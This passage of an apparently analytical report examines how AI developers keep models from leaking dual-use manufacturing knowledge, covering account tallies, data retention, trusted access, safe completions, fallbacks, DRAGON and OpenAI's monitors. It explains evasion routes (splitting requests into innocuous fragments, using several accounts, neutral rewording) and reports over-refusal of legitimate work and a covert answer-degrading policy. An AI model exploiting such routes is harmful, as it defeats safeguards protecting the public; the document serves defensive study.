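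This approach suits OpenAI's view of the threat in biology and chemistry. The company worries less about one answer getting past one layer of defence because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help at several steps. Someone making thermal detectors would probably need the same, since each failed batch raises a new question. But OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" where knowledge is dual-use, and its description includes no error rates. Its examples also mainly involve repeated attempts to get prohibited help. A user whose every question stays within the rules would be caught only if the system recognised the larger pattern.

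Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the best public evidence that such patterns occur. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The report also describes five cases of biological research, chosen to show how hard the judgements are, and several weapons projects whose members split their work across many sessions.

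In the case closest to export control, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude, Anthropic's model, to seek dual-use goods through suppliers in other countries. The manager asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, not weapons engineering, and Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane. But briefings that the manager also wrote with Claude explicitly described the work as a way around European trade controls.

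These cases show that a set of answers can be revealing when no single answer is, but they are weaker evidence that automated counting can detect such sets. The first biology investigation began when an ordinary classifier blocked a single request, and investigators then looked further. In two other biology cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve, so it didn't have to decide whether the accumulated answers were hazardous. The company also chose its most notable cases. David Stiefel, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts in the report. However, the report covers only detected cases, and nobody outside the company can tell how many it missed.

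Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) did publish a test of a smaller system in *BioFirewall*. Their program checks AI-generated plans for editing genomes and allows, flags or refuses each one. They assume an adversary who can submit any number of plans and control their order and timing within a session. A session monitor looks for hazards spread over several plans, and it intercepted the attacks "it was built to detect". The test checks that the monitor works as designed, but gives little idea of how it would perform against someone who hadn't seen the design, or who divided the work in a way its makers hadn't thought of.

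Their evidence on honest users has a similar weakness, which they report. BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans are independent, the true rate of wrongful refusals is probably below about 1%. But the team generated all 288 from three templates, and if only the templates count as independent, the upper bound rises to 63%. A developer testing a cumulative guard needs many users with different reasons for asking, because variations on a few conversations will mostly produce the same result.

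### Privacy and the length of the memory

A guard can't count across conversations unless someone keeps a record of them. Many business customers had bought access with zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and answers once it has processed a request. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days for its most capable models, on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The company said it did this because some attacks become visible only when its systems analyse many requests together. Anthropic says its staff can't read the retained conversations by default.

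Banks, hospitals and law firms objected. Some have legal duties about who may see their documents, and many would have had to change contracts and notify their own customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's requirement with Private Safety Processing, an alternative that OpenAI was testing in August. It searches related interactions for patterns while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives only the category and severity of an alert. A customer who wants to appeal can share the underlying conversation.

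Anthropic later moved toward a similar approach. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed with more than 100 customers, in which companies can keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitoring examines a rolling window of activity and sends any flags to the customer's staff, so Anthropic employees don't need to review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on two of the models that the 30-day rule had covered.

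Sending flags to the customer works well when a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to know, but it works badly when the customer is collecting the withheld knowledge. OpenAI's design handles that case better because OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it. However, a bare category such as "weapons, high severity" doesn't let a reviewer check whether the count was right, so an innocent customer may have to give up some privacy to show that it did nothing wrong.

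How long a guard keeps its records also matters. With a 30-day window, someone who asks one question every five weeks will never have two on record at once, but a permanent record would still include a student's questions years into their career. A guard could reduce this conflict by discarding the conversations and keeping only a tally, such as "detector entry, facts 2 and 4 supplied, March", which reveals far less about the user than their messages do. The tally would still disclose an interest in controlled technology, and anyone disputing a refusal would have no transcript to cite.

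### Honest researchers and people with several accounts

Research normally involves long series of closely related questions. A doctoral student studying why detectors fail might ask about coatings in October, baking in November and vacuum seals in January. By spring the student could have received the same facts as a smuggler, and a tally couldn't distinguish the two. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and it withheld their names because identifying them could endanger them. In the New York Times article on the company's report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic's representative said the company didn't know whether the research was for weapons.

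A developer should therefore use the tally only to decide whether to withhold the next decisive fact. If the student reaches the limit on detector manufacturing, the model can still discuss optics, statistics and the wording of a thesis. Suspending the student's account would end that help too. For people doing legitimate work, verification through trusted access is a better remedy than asking fewer questions. To judge the person, a developer needs evidence beyond the count, such as the procurement manager's statement about evading trade controls.

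Counting by account also assumes that each account has one user. Anthropic found an account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. If a guard added up everything they asked, it could find a hazardous combination that no single customer had assembled. The same could happen to an engineering company whose staff share a login. Safety identifiers for individual users help if the company that assigns them is honest and careful.

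The opposite problem arises when one person uses several accounts. Under a limit of 2 bits each, two accounts can together obtain all 4 bits of the camera setting. Developers can try to link accounts through payment details or network addresses, but a mistaken link adds one user's tally to another's. Even when a link is correct, developers may learn little about what each account was for. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group developing software for armed drones, but the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

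Bans have a limited effect on determined users. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind one research platform, its operator regained access within days. The platform also sent a competitor's model questions that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic could not count those. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers affected, which can help them investigate a known group. A shared running tally for every user would be more thorough, but would require competing companies to pool records of what millions of people ask. Without one, each developer can limit only what its own models contribute, so a user with accounts at three developers has three separate allowances.

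## Applying the tests in order and choosing a response

The tests drawn from export control, classification and database auditing check different things, so a guard needs to apply them in a set order. If it first checked whether an answer is public, it would have to search the literature for every question about lenses and smoke. The five-test procedure below is a new combination of rules that officials, judges and researchers devised for other purposes. No regulator has adopted it, and its overall error rate is unknown.

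### Five tests in order

1. **Entry.** Does a list entry cover what the answer could help someone to make or do? If not, the model answers in full.
2. **Contribution.** Would the answer supply anything peculiarly responsible for that outcome, as in the EAR's "required" test? If not, the model answers in full.
3. **Openness.** Is the answer a general principle, or truly public in the form the user wants? If so, the model answers in full.
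4. **Missing link.** Given what this user already has, would the answer bring the outcome within reach or much closer? If not, the model answers and the guard adds any decisive fact to the user's tally.
5. **Identity.** Who is asking, and has the developer verified that they may have this knowledge? If so, the model answers within the approved use. If not, the guard chooses a more limited response.

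Later tests take more work and are more intrusive. The entry and contribution tests require only the question, the draft answer, the list and the experts' notes. The openness test may require a search, and the missing-link test requires the whole conversation and the tally. Only the identity test requires personal information, so most users never have to say who they are.

The entry and contribution tests depend on what the answer would do, not how the user words the question, so they can catch a bare column of oven readings or a reply that only names a baking schedule.

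The guard should apply the tests to every plausible answer to the question, because a refusal triggered only by the true answer would reveal that answer. It then records the entry, the deciding test and a one-sentence explanation.

### Why content comes before stated intent

A model that starts from the user's apparent purpose can be swayed by wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe giving o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, two differently worded requests for exactly the same technical information. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. A user seeking the detector process would soon learn to ask in neutral technical language.

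People with something to hide have the most reason to learn how to make their questions sound harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Refusing a harmless question because of its wording hurts honest users, such as a fire instructor who asks how soldiers "see people through smoke". If the guard looks at the content first, the instructor's clumsy wording does no harm.

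A guard can still refuse a question because of the user's declared intent, but a reassuring statement shouldn't lead it to release anything it would otherwise withhold. Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model should refuse a user who clearly states a wish to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Reassuring statements are less reliable because anyone who wants the detector process gains by claiming to be a student, while few people gain anything by inventing a threat.

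OpenAI applies the same asymmetry to accounts. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This is reasonable if the flag rests on good evidence, but innocent users flagged by mistake lose answers that everyone else can get. When the guard refuses because of a flag, it should record the flag as the reason. If it recorded that the answer contained withheld knowledge, a reviewer would look for the error in the wrong place.

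### Six questions about the camera

Suppose the developer uses the camera entry drafted earlier, which covers making a microbolometer array and running a camera with such an array above 9 hertz. Only the engineer in the last row is a verified user, and the figures are invented.

| Request | Deciding test | Recorded reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks why detector makers want a material whose resistance changes sharply with temperature | Openness | Commonly taught physics | Full answer |
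| A volunteer fire brigade asks which of two cameras to buy | Entry | Choosing a finished camera is not a listed outcome | Full answer |
| A technician asks how to repair a camera in which several rows of the detector have gone dead | Identity, for one part of the answer | Outside checks contribute nothing to making an array, but resealing the detector's vacuum package is a production step | Full answer on the outside checks, general answer on the package |
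| A user asks whether an oven that cooled from 300 to 60 degrees in 80 minutes cooled at 3 degrees a minute | Contribution | The user supplied the figures and the answer is a division | Full answer |
| A user pastes eight public extracts and asks for them in the order that makes a working detector | Identity | No source gives the sequence, and the experts' notes mark it as decisive | Refusal to order them, with an offer to explain each extract |
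| A verified engineer at a camera maker asks for detector process settings | Identity | The approved project covers detector production | Full answer, with monitoring |

The procedure lets the guard answer the student's question, even though a textbook principle can be exactly what a struggling team needs, as with the French physicists in Judge Warren's opinion. That risk is a reason to withhold even taught physics from a user whose test log shows that they have missed it. The procedure accepts the risk because any engineer can look up a principle taught in schools, and a guard that withheld principles from people who seemed confused would mostly turn away students.

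In the case of the two cameras, people are more likely to disagree about the buyer. A purchasing agent could use the same comparison to choose equipment for a country under sanctions, as the procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look for suppliers. That would be a good reason to refuse under a rule against evading trade controls, but not under a rule about withheld knowledge, because nobody could learn how to build a detector from the comparison.

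People disagree about whether the entry covers repair. It mentions "making" an array, and the technician wants to mend one. A strict reader would say repair is not covered, since export officials name repair when they want to control it, as in the ITAR. Another reader would say it is covered, since resealing a package takes the same skill whether the detector is new or ten years old. The recorded reason supports the second reading, but the entry itself should state which is right. In the meantime, the technician can learn that whole dead rows often come from a fault in the readout electronics, and can check the connectors first.

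The cooling figures are correct, since 240 degrees in 80 minutes is 3 degrees a minute. If the user had written 5, and that mistake had been ruining every batch, the model's correction would fix the process. Under the procedure, the model gives the correction because anyone with a calculator could have found it, though some people would withhold it on the grounds that it has the same effect as revealing a secret. If the user instead asks whether 3 degrees a minute is slow enough for a working detector, the model would be confirming a process setting, so the guard would have to continue to the later tests.

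Ordering the extracts is harder to judge than it looks in the table. Some of the order is obvious, since nobody can test a detector before making it. If all of it were obvious, the model could give the answer under the missing-link test. A historian reviewing the same extracts could reasonably feel insulted by the refusal, but the model can still sort the extracts by publication date. The decision depends on the experts' note that the working sequence is decisive and unpublished, so the refusal would be wrong if that note were outdated.

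Even the engineer's request leaves room for doubt. The developer verified the engineer for a project that may include a colleague from abroad. Under the EAR, giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States counts as an export to that colleague's country. The engineer might also ask how to remove the 9 hertz limit from another company's camera, though detector production doesn't require removing it. A cautious guard would send that question to a human reviewer, while a more generous one would allow it because the company vouched for the engineer and the developer can see what the engineer asks.

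### Choosing a response

Once the guard has decided that an answer would supply withheld knowledge, it can do several things short of silence. Most of them resemble something that exporters or officials already do:

| Response | When it suits | Nearest counterpart in export control |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The question leaves by one of the first four tests | No licence needed |
| General-level answer | Part of a useful answer lies outside the entry | Sending the brochure and keeping back the production drawings |
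| Fallback | A weaker model can help without supplying the withheld part | Selling a 9 hertz version of a faster camera |
| Refusal | Nothing useful remains outside the entry, or the user has declared harmful intent | Denying a licence |
| Human review | The guard can't settle a test and the user can wait | Officials' review of a licence application |
| Verified access | The user has a need that the developer can check | A licence, or a licence exception with conditions |

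OpenAI trains its models to give general-level answers themselves, under the name safe completion. Yuan and colleagues begin by showing a model examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. They then let the model practise on safety-related prompts and reward each answer by

r = h × s,

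where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a relevant alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal. Applied to the dead rows in the technician's camera, with invented scores, the reward works like this:

| Draft answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions for resealing the package | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
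| Outside checks, with some borderline detail about the seal | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Outside checks and a general account of the package | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the scores means no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. If the team had added them, the complete instructions would score 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, which would give the model little incentive to refuse.

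OpenAI also changed the policy behind s. The earlier rule was based on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one is based on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm by giving a procedure, solving a problem, disclosing sensitive data or suggesting ideas. The new rule is close to the contribution test, but it covers harm in general rather than a list of named outcomes.

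To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and gave them about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model graded the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, though slightly worse on openly malicious ones, where the team thinks the additional failures were mild. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and an answer with some safety advice the next one up.

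The human evaluation is better evidence because the reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Another comparison suggests that the remaining failures also became less serious. On prompts about biological risk, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking carried moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. Those two models differ in much more than their safety training, so this gap can't be attributed to the safe-completion method alone.

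Safe completion scores each answer separately, so it does not solve the problem of fragments. Ten high-level answers may add up to a detailed one, and a model trained always to offer something may give out more fragments than a model that refuses. The guard still has to track what the answers reveal together. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more conservative approach that changes only the content of refusals, not the decision to refuse, by adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

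A fallback sends the question to a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one in a public product. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra classifiers for sensitive subjects. In Anthropic's own apps, a question that triggers one of these classifiers goes automatically to a model from the weaker Opus class, and the user sees which model answered. Companies that use Fable through its programming interface have the request blocked by default and receive the category of reason, but they can choose to have the weaker model answer instead. OpenAI lets users choose whether to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT or its coding tool, Codex.

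Falling back to an older model works well when the danger comes from a newer model's skill, such as its ability to plan a long project or diagnose a failed batch. It works poorly for a single withheld fact, because the older model may know the fact just as well. A developer who has withheld the detector process should therefore fall back to a model that never learned it. Even that model might be able to put eight pasted extracts in order, so the table above shows a refusal for that request.

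Human review is slow, and most chatbot users won't wait for it. It makes more sense for a customer with a continuing project, who can accept a general answer today and a decision next week.

### Verified access, licences and end-user checks

An export licence names the item or technology, the recipient and the use, and it can carry conditions. A licence exception in the regulations lets an exporter who meets its terms send the item without applying for a licence. One EAR exception for technology requires the recipient to promise in writing not to pass it on to certain countries without permission. End-user checks test whether the recipient is who they claim to be and does what they said they would. Officials can visit a buyer before granting a licence, or afterwards to check whether exported items, such as cameras, are still there.

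Trusted access combines features of all three. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for verifiable identity, proof of affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research must fit the organisation's mission, and the organisation may use the programme only for the activities in its approved application. Once the organisation is approved, its staff don't need permission for each question, so in daily use the arrangement more closely resembles a licence exception.

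The organisation must also keep its application up to date, name someone to oversee access and watch for misuse by insiders, and report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it considers this necessary. The organisation's promises carry more weight than a line typed into a chat, because a false statement on the form is a breach of contract. US guidance similarly lets exporters rely on customers' statements, generally, unless they see warning signs, such as a buyer who won't say what a product is for.

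Verified users get more access, but some limits remain. OpenAI blocks ordinary users of GPT-5.6 from getting some help that would make dual-use laboratory work easier, such as troubleshooting or scaling up a restricted process. Vetted organisations can get some of that help, but the company continues to monitor them and still blocks the highest-risk categories. OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which uses the programme's earlier name, describes the content that remains blocked as associated with "weaponization or other acute risks". Under a comparable rule for the camera example, a verified manufacturer could get the detector process, but nobody could get help fitting the detector to a guided weapon.

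Anthropic also divides access by model. Its Fable models still block professional biology and drug-development questions, as *Expanding support for scientists* explains. A separate life-sciences programme gives vetted professionals more capable models with looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model is available only to vetted organisations. Dividing access this way makes enforcement simpler, because a user without clearance never reaches the unrestricted model. But a person with a small gap in their credentials loses access to the best model for a whole field.

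People without an institution lose the most from such arrangements, since OpenAI's biology form is for organisations. Even eligible users may not get help when they need it. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes leaving Codex to work overnight before a deadline. It stopped and displayed a notice that eligible researchers could apply for trusted access. The user asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same notice again. One complaint can't show how common this is, but it shows the value of offering a partial answer alongside the application form.

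End-user checks don't work fully for knowledge, because nobody can take back an answer or count its copies the way an official can count cameras in a warehouse. But a developer sees each new question as the verified engineer asks it, so it can still step in, which an exporter can't do after sending a complete set of drawings. If someone approved to improve detector yields starts asking about defeating frame-rate limits, the developer can act before giving the next answer.

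### Telling users that an answer is limited

In June 2026 Anthropic tried weakening answers without telling the user, a response that doesn't appear in the table above. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, had visible fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the system card's original passage, under which the safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic would make Fable less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting its internal signals or adding a small set of specially trained parameters. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its launch announcement listed the visible safeguards but not these.

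Researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports objections from people who seldom agree, including open-source developers and AI safety researchers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Some critics distinguished limiting a model from hiding the limit. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the visible filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated views, and calls only the hidden limit "damaging".

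Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to developers, which said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that companies using the API would be given a reason. The revised system card describes the new arrangement. The restriction itself remained, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

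The company said it kept the safeguard secret because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes time to build. It said a hidden one could target fewer requests and produce very few false positives. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that many automated attacks try thousands of prompts and keep those that don't trigger a block. If the only sign of a block is a slightly worse answer, the attacker learns much less. The essay also raises the question of why Anthropic didn't use silent safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where the dangers seem greater, if silence protects so well.

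Anthropic warned that with visible limits, users might see more false positives. One reader who commented on the essay had already been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and admitted that the work was good enough that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice. Users can't report a mistaken limit they can't detect, and according to the essay, such reports made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. Without them, a safeguard could also grow in scope while outsiders saw only a model that seemed to be getting worse.

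Hidden weakening also does harm that a refusal doesn't. Suppose a brigade's technician asks how to check a repaired camera's temperature readings, and the guard misclassifies this as a question about making detectors. If refused, the technician will call the manufacturer, but if given a deliberately poor answer, they may put a faulty camera back on the fire engine. Engineers who know that some replies are secretly worse also can't rely on the correct ones, because they can't tell which are which. The essay reports that its author and friends who work on AI safety couldn't work out whether their own research would trigger the safeguard, and became reluctant to use Fable at all.

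A guard can say that an answer is limited without revealing what has been withheld. Public bodies do this when they neither confirm nor deny holding information, since the requester still knows that they have declined to answer. For the camera, the notice could state that the answer is limited under the published detector entry and explain how to apply for verified access or ask for a review. The notice should be the same for every question of that form, so that it doesn't reveal which step is decisive. General-level answers need the notice as much as refusals do, because a reader may otherwise mistake a shortened account of the vacuum package for a complete one.

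## Building a guard that reasons over the rules

To apply the five tests, a guard has to compare possible answers with a list entry in about the time a user will wait for a reply. Each published design does part of this. The two most useful to study are DRAGON, which researchers built for withheld knowledge, and a two-tier monitor that OpenAI runs on its public models.

### DRAGON's store of forbidden prompts

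*DRAGON* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for a model that still contains the knowledge its developer wants to withhold. The guard changes the prompt, not the model's parameters, so it also works on a model that the developer can access only through another company's service.

It begins with a store of forbidden prompts. For each one, a language model writes four paraphrases, and the store keeps the paraphrase closest in meaning to the original. The store contains no answers, so a thief who copied it would learn which questions are forbidden but not how to answer them. Wang and colleagues also trained a scoring model on synthetic harmful and harmless questions. When a new question x arrives, DRAGON combines the store and the scorer in one confidence score:

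f(x, D) = I( p(x) > τ₁ ) + max BERTScore(d, x) + ROUGE-L(D, x)

- **D** is the store and **d** is one prompt in it. The maximum runs over every d in D.
- **p(x)** is the scorer's estimate of the probability that the question is harmful. **I** is 1 if that estimate exceeds the threshold **τ₁** and 0 otherwise, so the scorer adds a whole point or nothing.
- **BERTScore** measures similarity of meaning. A language model represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, and the score is high when most words in one text have a close match in the other.
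- **ROUGE-L** measures shared wording. It depends on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

If f is above a second threshold, τ, DRAGON intervenes. Otherwise the main model receives the question unchanged.

When DRAGON intervenes, it retrieves the safety policy that fits the question, and a guard model writes reasoning instructions for answering or declining it. The main model then receives the policy, the question and the instructions. For hazardous knowledge, Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the instructions. They considered an outside service acceptable because hazardous questions, unlike hospital records, contain no private data. That reasoning would fail if an engineer pasted a company's confidential test log into the conversation.

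The team tested DRAGON on nine models with WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that knows nothing about the subject should score about 25%. They measured general knowledge with questions from MMLU, a broad exam, mostly on neighbouring subjects. The scores for two of the models, in per cent, show the pattern:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
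|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unprotected | 73.1 | 54.9 | 46.7 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RMU | 66.8 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DRAGON | 26.2 | 23.5 | 27.9 | 68.0 |
| Yi 34B, unprotected | 74.9 | 55.9 | 48.6 | 72.2 |
| Yi 34B with RMU | 30.6 | 54.9 | 27.9 | 70.7 |
| Yi 34B with DRAGON | 31.5 | 27.9 | 28.9 | 72.2 |

RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, worked unevenly and removed some general knowledge. DRAGON lowered scores on every hazardous subject to near chance without changing the general scores, which suggests that it seldom mistook an ordinary science question for a hazardous one. But the knowledge is still in the model. The low scores show that DRAGON recognised the questions and that the model followed the instructions, and the model will fully answer a question that DRAGON fails to recognise.

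On these tests, the detector flagged 98.9% of the biology questions, 98.3% of the chemistry questions and 96.7% of the cybersecurity questions. A classifier based on GPT-4o did slightly better on chemistry and cybersecurity but worse on biology.

The written instructions also seem to matter. In a separate test, the team made a model forget invented authors and measured the result with a score that combines leaked facts and lost usefulness, where lower is better. With the smallest set of authors, DRAGON scored 21.4 with the instructions and 43.9 without them. Replies with the instructions also stayed much closer to the user's question than a stock refusal. That supports tailored refusals, although the test used facts about fictional people, which are very different from hazardous knowledge such as a manufacturing process.

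### What similarity misses in a fragment

Every WMDP question is complete, so a reader can tell from the question alone what knowledge answering it requires, which is often impossible with a fragment. Suppose the store contains the prompt "What baking schedule produces a working microbolometer array?" and the threshold τ is 1.5. In the table below, the ROUGE-L values come from the actual wording and the other scores are invented.

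| New question | Scorer | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which baking schedule gives a working microbolometer array? | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 2.70 | Flagged |
| What museum displays a working microbolometer array? | 0 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 1.52 | Flagged |
| Which of these schedules goes with the second coating? | 0 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 | Passed |

The last question is the one from the failed batch, where a one-line answer would reveal the decisive match. It shares no words with the stored prompt, while the museum visitor's harmless question repeats the prompt's most distinctive phrase. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because any value low enough to catch the coating question would also catch questions from the museum visitor and many other people.

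A better scorer would probably clear the museum visitor. It would still find little to match in the coating question, which doesn't mention a detector. The developer could add fragments to the store, but "Which of these schedules goes with the second coating?" would then match questions from bakers and potters. A store full of decisive fragments would also be worth stealing, even without the answers. Scoring the whole conversation would include the pasted documents but dilute the match, since most of a long conversation doesn't resemble any stored prompt.

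DRAGON's reasoning can't catch a fragment that its detector misses, because it starts only after the detector has flagged a question as forbidden and decides only how the model should respond. A guard for fragments needs to reason earlier, when deciding whether the answer would supply something withheld.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

The monitor that OpenAI described for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 scans messages in every conversation, in two stages. A fast topical classifier first determines whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It passes any such content to a safety reasoner, a model specially trained to reason about safety policy. The reasoner determines which part of a threat taxonomy, if any, the generated response falls into, and the system blocks responses in the high-risk parts.

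With this order, the first stage can be crude if it errs towards flagging too much. If thermal detectors were one of the subjects, the fire instructor's question about windows would trigger the classifier, the reasoner would find nothing high-risk in the answer, and the instructor would get it after a short delay. But the reasoner can't correct a miss, because a response that the first stage doesn't flag never reaches it by that route. A column of oven readings that doesn't mention a camera could therefore pass, however well the reasoner works. OpenAI tunes its small classifiers for high recall for this reason, but that is of limited use when a fragment gives no sign of its topic.

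A developer could have the first stage send a message to the reasoner if anything earlier in the conversation related to a list entry, or if the user's tally already contained a decisive fact. The coating question would then reach the reasoner because of the documents pasted before it.

For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that check the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each word, for patterns that tend to come before harmful content. When one appears, the system pauses the answer and runs a second check for real harm, then either resumes the answer or blocks the rest. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ, and it applies the pausing system only to higher-risk uses. The third model, Luna, uses the older kind of topical classifier.

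Activation classifiers might catch some fragments that text classifiers miss. A model that knows the detector process may represent detectors internally while it completes the column of oven readings, even though neither the question nor the answer mentions them. OpenAI has not reported testing this. Activation classifiers would also work less well on a model whose developer had removed its knowledge of the process, since that model could fill in a missing reading by arithmetic without representing detectors.

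### What changed for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that keep both tiers and the activation classifiers. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated at its highest level of cybersecurity capability. The card's threat model includes a cybersecurity version of the fragment problem, in which users combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools. OpenAI's most direct response was to give the monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk, which helps only once an account has attracted suspicion.

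Much of the published improvement is in the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test prompts designed to get around its cybersecurity training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor itself performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. The company also expected the stricter safeguards to interrupt legitimate work at first, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

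The main new component is a misalignment monitor, which reviews the model's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. It can pause or end a task. It is meant to stop the model from doing things like deleting files the user never mentioned, so it does little about a user who is collecting withheld knowledge.

This monitor runs alongside the model's work, though, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. That may be tolerable for a long task with many steps, where stopping halfway still prevents most of the damage. But it is poorly suited to protecting withheld knowledge, because stopping an answer doesn't take back the decisive oven temperature once the user has read it. A guard for the detector entry has to finish its check before that part of the answer appears on the screen.

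### Judging the question, the answer or both

A guard that reads only the question takes little compute and can stop a request before the main model runs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a recent example. Its smaller version has 0.8 billion parameters and scored an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven public sets of prompts, ahead of open guards with up to 27 billion. F1 is high only if a guard catches most harmful cases and most of what it flags is harmful. The prompt sets test for recognisable kinds of harm, such as fraud or violence, where the purpose is usually clear from the question.

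Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust LLM Unlearning via Post Judgment and Multi-round Thinking* that filters that read only the prompt failed on composite questions. Their remedy, PoRT, also judges the draft answer. Guided by a few worked examples, the main model cleans up the user's question and drafts an answer to the cleaned version. A separate module then evaluates the cleaned question and the draft together. If the system has low confidence in the output, the model reconsiders it in further rounds. The developer can add worked examples as new kinds of evasion appear, without retraining the model.

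Judging the answer alone would be no better than judging the question alone. "The third one" means nothing without the question about the coating, but read with it, it may be the most valuable sentence in the conversation. The guard also needs the pasted documents, since they determine what "third" refers to and what the user already has. PoRT's cleaning step could be a weakness here if it removed a test log that looked irrelevant. In OpenAI's own tests, the two-tier monitor caught more high-risk cases overall than either its prompt check or its answer check did alone.

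The developer pays for a draft answer that the user may never see, and generating it makes the user wait. The draft also brings back the problem from database auditing, so the guard should use it only to find out what kind of information the answer would disclose, and then treat every answer of that kind alike.

### Fixed labels or a written policy

People label thousands of examples according to a policy, and an ordinary safety classifier learns to reproduce those labels. The classifier's input doesn't include the policy itself, so if the policy changes, the developer has to relabel the examples and train the classifier again.

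OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard that anyone can download, in versions of 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It takes a written policy and some content, which can be a single message or a whole chat, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI developed the method on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding the model when its verdicts matched those of human experts. Because the guard reads the policy each time, a developer can change a rule by editing the text. OpenAI often launches a model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

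This suits list entries, which change often. An expert who finds that a step now appears in textbooks can update the notes the same day, and an expiry date or a newly decided case takes effect without retraining.

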